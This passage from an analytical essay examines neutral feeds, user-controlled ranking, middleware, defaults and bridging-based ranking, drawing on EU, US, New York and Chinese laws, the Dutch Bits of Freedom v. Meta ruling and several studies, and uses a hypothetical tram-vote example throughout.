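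## Neutral feeds and user-controlled ranking: proposals and trials

Feed neutrality would bind a platform to a ranking rule that doesn't favour any content or use personal data. User-controlled ranking would let readers choose the rule or write their own. Under either reform, the operator would not choose which reports readers saw. Readers would then have less reason to wonder about the operator's motives, and the operator could more plausibly say that it had merely left some reports out.

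### Laws on personalised feeds

The best-known neutral rule is newest-first order. A platform can also avoid personalisation by showing everyone the same items, such as the day's most popular posts. Lawmakers have mostly restricted the use of personal data and let platforms decide what to rank by instead.

| Law | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | The largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (Article 38), and users must be able to reach and change their choice easily (Article 27) | In force for the largest platforms since 2023 |
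| Filter Bubble Transparency Act (US) | Large platforms would have to offer a feed that uses only data the user supplied for that purpose, such as which accounts they follow | Still a bill at the end of 2025; the Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House did not |
| SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | Platforms need a parent's consent before giving a minor a personalised feed | Final rules came out in July 2026 and take effect on 25 January 2027 |
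| Rules on algorithmic recommendation (China) | Providers must let users turn off recommendations or stop the targeting of their personal characteristics | In force since March 2022 |

New York's SAFE for Kids Act resembles California's SB 976. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* says a feed counts as "addictive" if it selects users' posts based on information persistently tied to the viewer or their device, or on the viewer's earlier interactions. According to Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark For Age*, newest-first feeds are generally exempt, and a platform can't exclude a child whose parent withholds consent. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act* says the attorney general can enforce the law only after 24 July 2027.

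None of these opt-outs would apply to Feed B. It shows every reader the same ten reports, so its operator needs no personal data, and it could even serve as the alternative that Article 38 requires. A version of Feed C that uses one click prediction for the whole city might also qualify. China's rules also require providers to promote "mainstream values", so a feed can be untargeted and still be far from neutral about content.

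Article 27 also requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, so Feed B's operator would have to disclose that the feed favours reports that support the tram. However, few readers would look there before voting.

### A court order to keep the user's choice

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested Articles 27 and 38 in court when it sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Facebook and Instagram already offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the case in detail.

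On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken both articles. It held that moving between sections of an app isn't a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people repeat their choice causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Meta had to preserve the choice and make it as easy to find as the button for sorting comments.

Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users still lacked them in mid-March. An appeals court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Meta also plans to contest the order in full proceedings, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta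 to offer chronological feeds*. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that the group's staff were using Meta's platforms more than ever before to check whether Meta was complying.

The automatic reset is easier to call an act than most of what platforms do with feeds. A reader who selects newest-first has set up some protection against ranking by clicks, and a platform that quietly undoes that choice resembles the enemy in McMahan's example who removes a net someone else put up. The reader has grounds for complaint even if both feeds show the same ten reports.

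A platform can also keep the choice available but make it unattractive. In March 2026, EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, filed a complaint against YouTube under the same articles. According to EDRi (2026), users who switch off profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines (EDPB, 2025) tell platforms to present the options equally and to stop profiling people who have opted out. But DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) questions whether a completely non-personalised feed is very useful even when it works. If it isn't, many people will reject the neutral option no matter how the platform presents it.

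### Frequent posters under a neutral rule

Feed D shows that a rule can ignore content and still favour one side. If posts arrive at random, the average share of favourable reports in a newest-first feed is:

favourable share = n_f r_f / (n_f r_f + n_u r_u)

Here n_f and n_u are the numbers of favourable and unfavourable reports, and r_f and r_u are how often people post each one. With 20 reports on each side, the mix in the feed depends only on the posting rates. If supporters post four times as often as opponents, 80% of the feed will be favourable on average, even though the pool is balanced. Supporters would have to post about 14 times as often for there to be an even chance that all ten places in the feed are favourable.

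Defenders of newest-first can reply that a predictable bias is easier to correct than a hidden one. A reader who sees eight favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, and knows that supporters post four times as often as opponents, can divide the 8-to-2 ratio by four and correctly infer an even split. Readers of Feed B can't make this correction if they don't know how the operator chose the reports.

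That reply works only if readers know the posting rates as well as the rule. They can't learn from "newest first" how often each side posts, and many of Enke's participants failed to correct even for a rule they knew exactly. A predictable rule is also easier for campaigners to exploit, since they need only post more often. The reply supports disclosure more than neutrality, because Feed B's bias would be just as predictable if its operator announced that the feed showed only favourable reports.

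An operator can also choose a neutral rule for a biased purpose. Suppose an operator running Feed A notices that supporters post most, and switches to Feed D the week before the vote to help them. The new rule ignores content, but the operator chose it for its effect on content and so has the same aim as the operator of B. Neutrality is useful for limiting what an operator can do later. If a law had required newest-first order all along, the operator couldn't have timed the switch, and most of the responsibility for the imbalance would lie with the people who posted and those who wrote the law.

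### Buttons that may not work

The simplest user controls are buttons such as "Not interested", followed by filters for words and hashtags. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) notes that most existing tools remove unwanted content from what the platform has already selected. Sliders let users adjust the ranking itself. One tool cited in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reorders feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

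Two studies reached very different conclusions about how well YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations work. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, analysed data from 22,722 volunteers. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" about 43%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly rejected recommendations about it. "Not interested" removed 88% of recommendations on that topic from the home page but had little effect on those beside each video.

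Both results may be right, because a program will reject the same topic over and over, whereas a person presses the button once and expects it to work. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult users in the United States and found that 44% didn't know the button existed. If the button works only for people who know about it and use it repeatedly, it gives most users little say.

People can also click less, which requires no cooperation from the platform. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, a user gains from enjoyable content and loses when their opinion drifts. Clicking less is worthwhile only for users who care enough about keeping their opinion to give up some of that content. A tram supporter who enjoys favourable reports might understand this trade-off and still choose to keep clicking.

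### Ranking by third parties

Middleware is software from an independent provider that sits between a platform and its users and does some of the platform's work, such as ranking. Its advocates hope users will choose among competing providers, so that no single company decides what everyone sees. For example, a newspaper could offer a fact-checked feed, and a civil rights group one that reflects its own priorities.

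Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has allowed feeds ranked by outside servers since 2023. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the server, which returns an ordered list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on that list, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers built this way.

Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, examined 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and interviewed 24 people who had made feeds and two developers of feed-building tools. They used likes as a proxy for subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who views or saves a feed. About 44% of the feeds had no likes, and the rest had a median of three. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes, and the most popular had 50,757.

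The researchers found about 33 million Bluesky accounts and about 1.3 million likes across all custom feeds, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked any. More people may use custom feeds without liking them, but these figures don't suggest that most users have left the default feed. Some creators blamed Bluesky for hiding the alternatives. One said that new users see the same top feeds as two years ago.

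Bluesky also keeps some advantages of a conventional platform. Its own Discover feed can use data on clicks and views that outside developers have mostly lacked, though Bluesky has begun to share some of it. Feed creators are largely unpaid hobbyists, and the developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds said that donations no longer cover the cost of the servers. As Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, For You, a personalised feed, became the most liked custom feed. This could be a failure of the experiment or evidence that many people like personalised ranking when they are free to choose something else.

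Middleware shifts the ranking decision to whoever makes the feed. Most custom feeds match keywords, so a newest-first feed of posts containing "tram" would repeat the imbalance of Feed D. A campaigner could also offer a feed called "Tram news" that contains only favourable reports. The campaigner would be doing what the operator of B does, while Bluesky only passed on the list. Bluesky would therefore have a better claim to be a bystander than a platform that ranks posts itself, at least until it recommended the campaigner's feed.

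### Written instructions and personal agents

A newer idea is to let people describe the feed they want. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users type instructions such as "show me more posts about PEPFAR", the US programme against HIV and AIDS, and that a language model adjust the ranking. The settings would log every instruction, and users could edit old ones or adjust the strength of an instruction if the software had applied it too strongly. The aim is to follow people's conscious goals rather than the habits their clicks reveal.

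A user's instructions can leave the hardest choices to the software. "Show me tram news" doesn't specify how to balance reports for and against the tram, and "show me both sides" requires a model to classify which reports favour it. Users who ask for several things at once may also struggle to tell whether the feed has delivered them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) investigates this problem for feeds ranked by several values.

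Small tests suggest that being able to check results matters more than having many controls. For *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a tool for writing Bluesky feeds and had ten people compare three versions with increasingly rich controls. The richer versions didn't necessarily feel like more work. Participants' experience depended more on whether they could see what a change had done and fix it. In the tram example, a useful display would include the reports that the reader's rule had just excluded.

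A personal AI agent could do this work without the platform's permission by reordering the feed on the user's own device. Researchers have already used browser extensions to do this in experiments. But an agent that receives only Feed B's ten reports can't show the one on rising costs. It needs access to the full pool of 40. Bluesky's open design would allow that access, but most large platforms don't.

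Platforms and browser makers can also limit what such agents may do. Gamba and colleagues describe how Google now requires Chrome extensions to declare their filtering rules in advance and limits how many they can use. Google cited security and speed, but the change also weakened ad blockers. Firefox kept the older system. Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other services. Platform providers sit on its governing board, while organisations representing users have no formal role.

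### Users who steer other people's feeds

Users can also influence a recommender together without special tools. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw. The paper models a large group with popular tastes, a minority with different ones, and a recommender that can't learn every preference.

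A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose 90 readers have an interest of 1 in each of the ten favourable tram reports and none in the report on rising costs. Ten others have an interest of 1 in the cost report alone. The recommender looks for shared patterns in these scores and discards weak ones. The strength of each group's pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared scores:

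majority: √(90 × 10) = 30

minority: √10 ≈ 3.2

If the software discards patterns weaker than 4, it cannot detect the ten readers' interest and shows them favourable reports. If 45 of the majority fake an interest of 0.8 in the cost report, the second pattern's strength rises to about 4.9, so the software can recommend that report to the ten people who want it. Everyone else still gets a favourable report first, as they prefer. But if all 90 joined in, the strength would fall to about 3.1, because an interest in costs would look like part of the general taste.

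Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign can help the minority without making anyone's recommendations worse, but only if the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's. The participants must also boost the item enough for the software to detect it, but not so much that the software infers their own preferences incorrectly. They need to share information and care at least slightly about the minority. The platform can also benefit because the campaign increases engagement.

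In a simulation using data from Goodreads, a site for book lovers, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted readers improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. Getting 80% of a real site's mainstream readers to cooperate would be very hard, though campaigns on TikTok have organised readers to promote marginalised authors.

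Tram supporters could use the same methods to fill other people's feeds. They would then be acting on readers who had chosen neither the rule nor the campaign. An operator may therefore be right that users shaped a feed, even if those users are not the ones who read it.

### Defaults and consent

Survey results about what people want depend heavily on the question. People v. Big Tech, which opposes profiling, found in a 2024 poll that most respondents wanted profiling-based recommenders turned off (*Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*). Project DISCO, a publication backed by the technology industry, reports that 42% of consumers say personalised video feeds save them time. Both groups had an interest in the answer. Milli and colleagues asked participants about particular tweets, which makes their study better evidence. Participants liked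 the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the ranked political tweets less.

There are few good figures on what people do with these settings. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to help it find out how often users switch to a recommender without profiling. In online investing, Gamba and colleagues cite research in which people who had previously held only shares stayed at an automated adviser's default of 50% in shares. First-time users were the least likely to change it. People who leave their savings at the default will probably do the same with a feed, although money and news are different.

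Defaults can matter far more than the range of options. Suppose a platform offers Feeds A and B, 4% of readers switch from whichever is the default, and all of them trust what they see. Readers' average confidence in the tram is 88.4% if B is the default and 51.6% if A is. Readers are equally free to switch in both cases, yet the operator can raise average confidence by almost 37 points by making B the default.

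The result is more plausibly their own for the few users who do choose. Valid consent normally requires that a person understand what they are agreeing to, have a reasonable alternative and be able to change their mind. Someone who subscribes to a feed called "The case for the tram" can meet all three conditions, and it would be odd to say that its ten favourable reports intrude on them. The campaigner's "Tram news" fails the first condition because its name conceals the slant.

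Feeds can be hard to understand even when they are honestly labeled. Zhou and colleagues found that some creators weren't sure how the search patterns in their own feeds worked, so subscribers can hardly be expected to know. A reader who picks "newest first" has chosen that rule, but it is less clear that they have also accepted a resulting imbalance that the operator could foresee and they couldn't.

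A reader offered only Feeds C and D gets the same ten favourable reports whichever they choose, so their choice isn't evidence that they accepted the imbalance. Readers also can't consent on behalf of residents who never open the app.

A platform could avoid setting a default by asking each new user to choose a feed and remembering the answer. This would address the Dutch court's objection to choice fatigue, since people would choose only once. Some users would choose without much thought, however, and the platform would still decide which feeds to list and what to call them. User control can therefore make users responsible for some of a feed's effects, but it rarely relieves the platform of all responsibility.

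### Ranking for approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that people on opposite sides of a dispute both approve of, in the hope of reducing hostility. Its proponents do not claim that it is neutral. One simple version scores each item by its approval in whichever group likes it less.

| Report | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Overall approval if 80% of raters are supporters | Bridging score |
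|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter journeys elsewhere | 90% | 20% | 76% | 20% |
| A survey of current traffic | 65% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| The rising cost estimate | 15% | 80% | 28% | 15% |

Ranking by overall approval puts the report on shorter journeys first, because most raters support the tram. Bridging puts the traffic survey first. Unlike newest-first order, bridging doesn't reward a side for having more people or posting more often.

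X uses a related method to decide which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, to display under posts. Its software estimates people's viewpoints from their ratings, so nobody has to label them:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that viewpoints don't explain, and a note generally needs a high i_n to appear.

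One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge favoured political posts that appealed to both parties, and it reduced the time people spent on X. Across all five rankings, Stray and colleagues found that trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. Someone who values party loyalty might not see the second change as an improvement.

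The researchers say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. A platform with that aim ranks angrier posts low in order to change how people feel, so it can't say that it merely fails to show those posts, and it has to defend the change itself. Openness about the aim gives readers something definite to accept or reject, but it isn't enough to justify the aim, since the operator of Feed B could be equally open about wanting a yes vote.

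Bridging is easier to defend because it doesn't try to help either side win, but it could still affect the tram vote. The report on rising costs is true and important, but comes last in the table because supporters dislike it. The report on shorter journeys also ranks low, so readers could miss each side's best argument. If that left undecided voters inclined to keep things as they are, bridging would help the tram's opponents.
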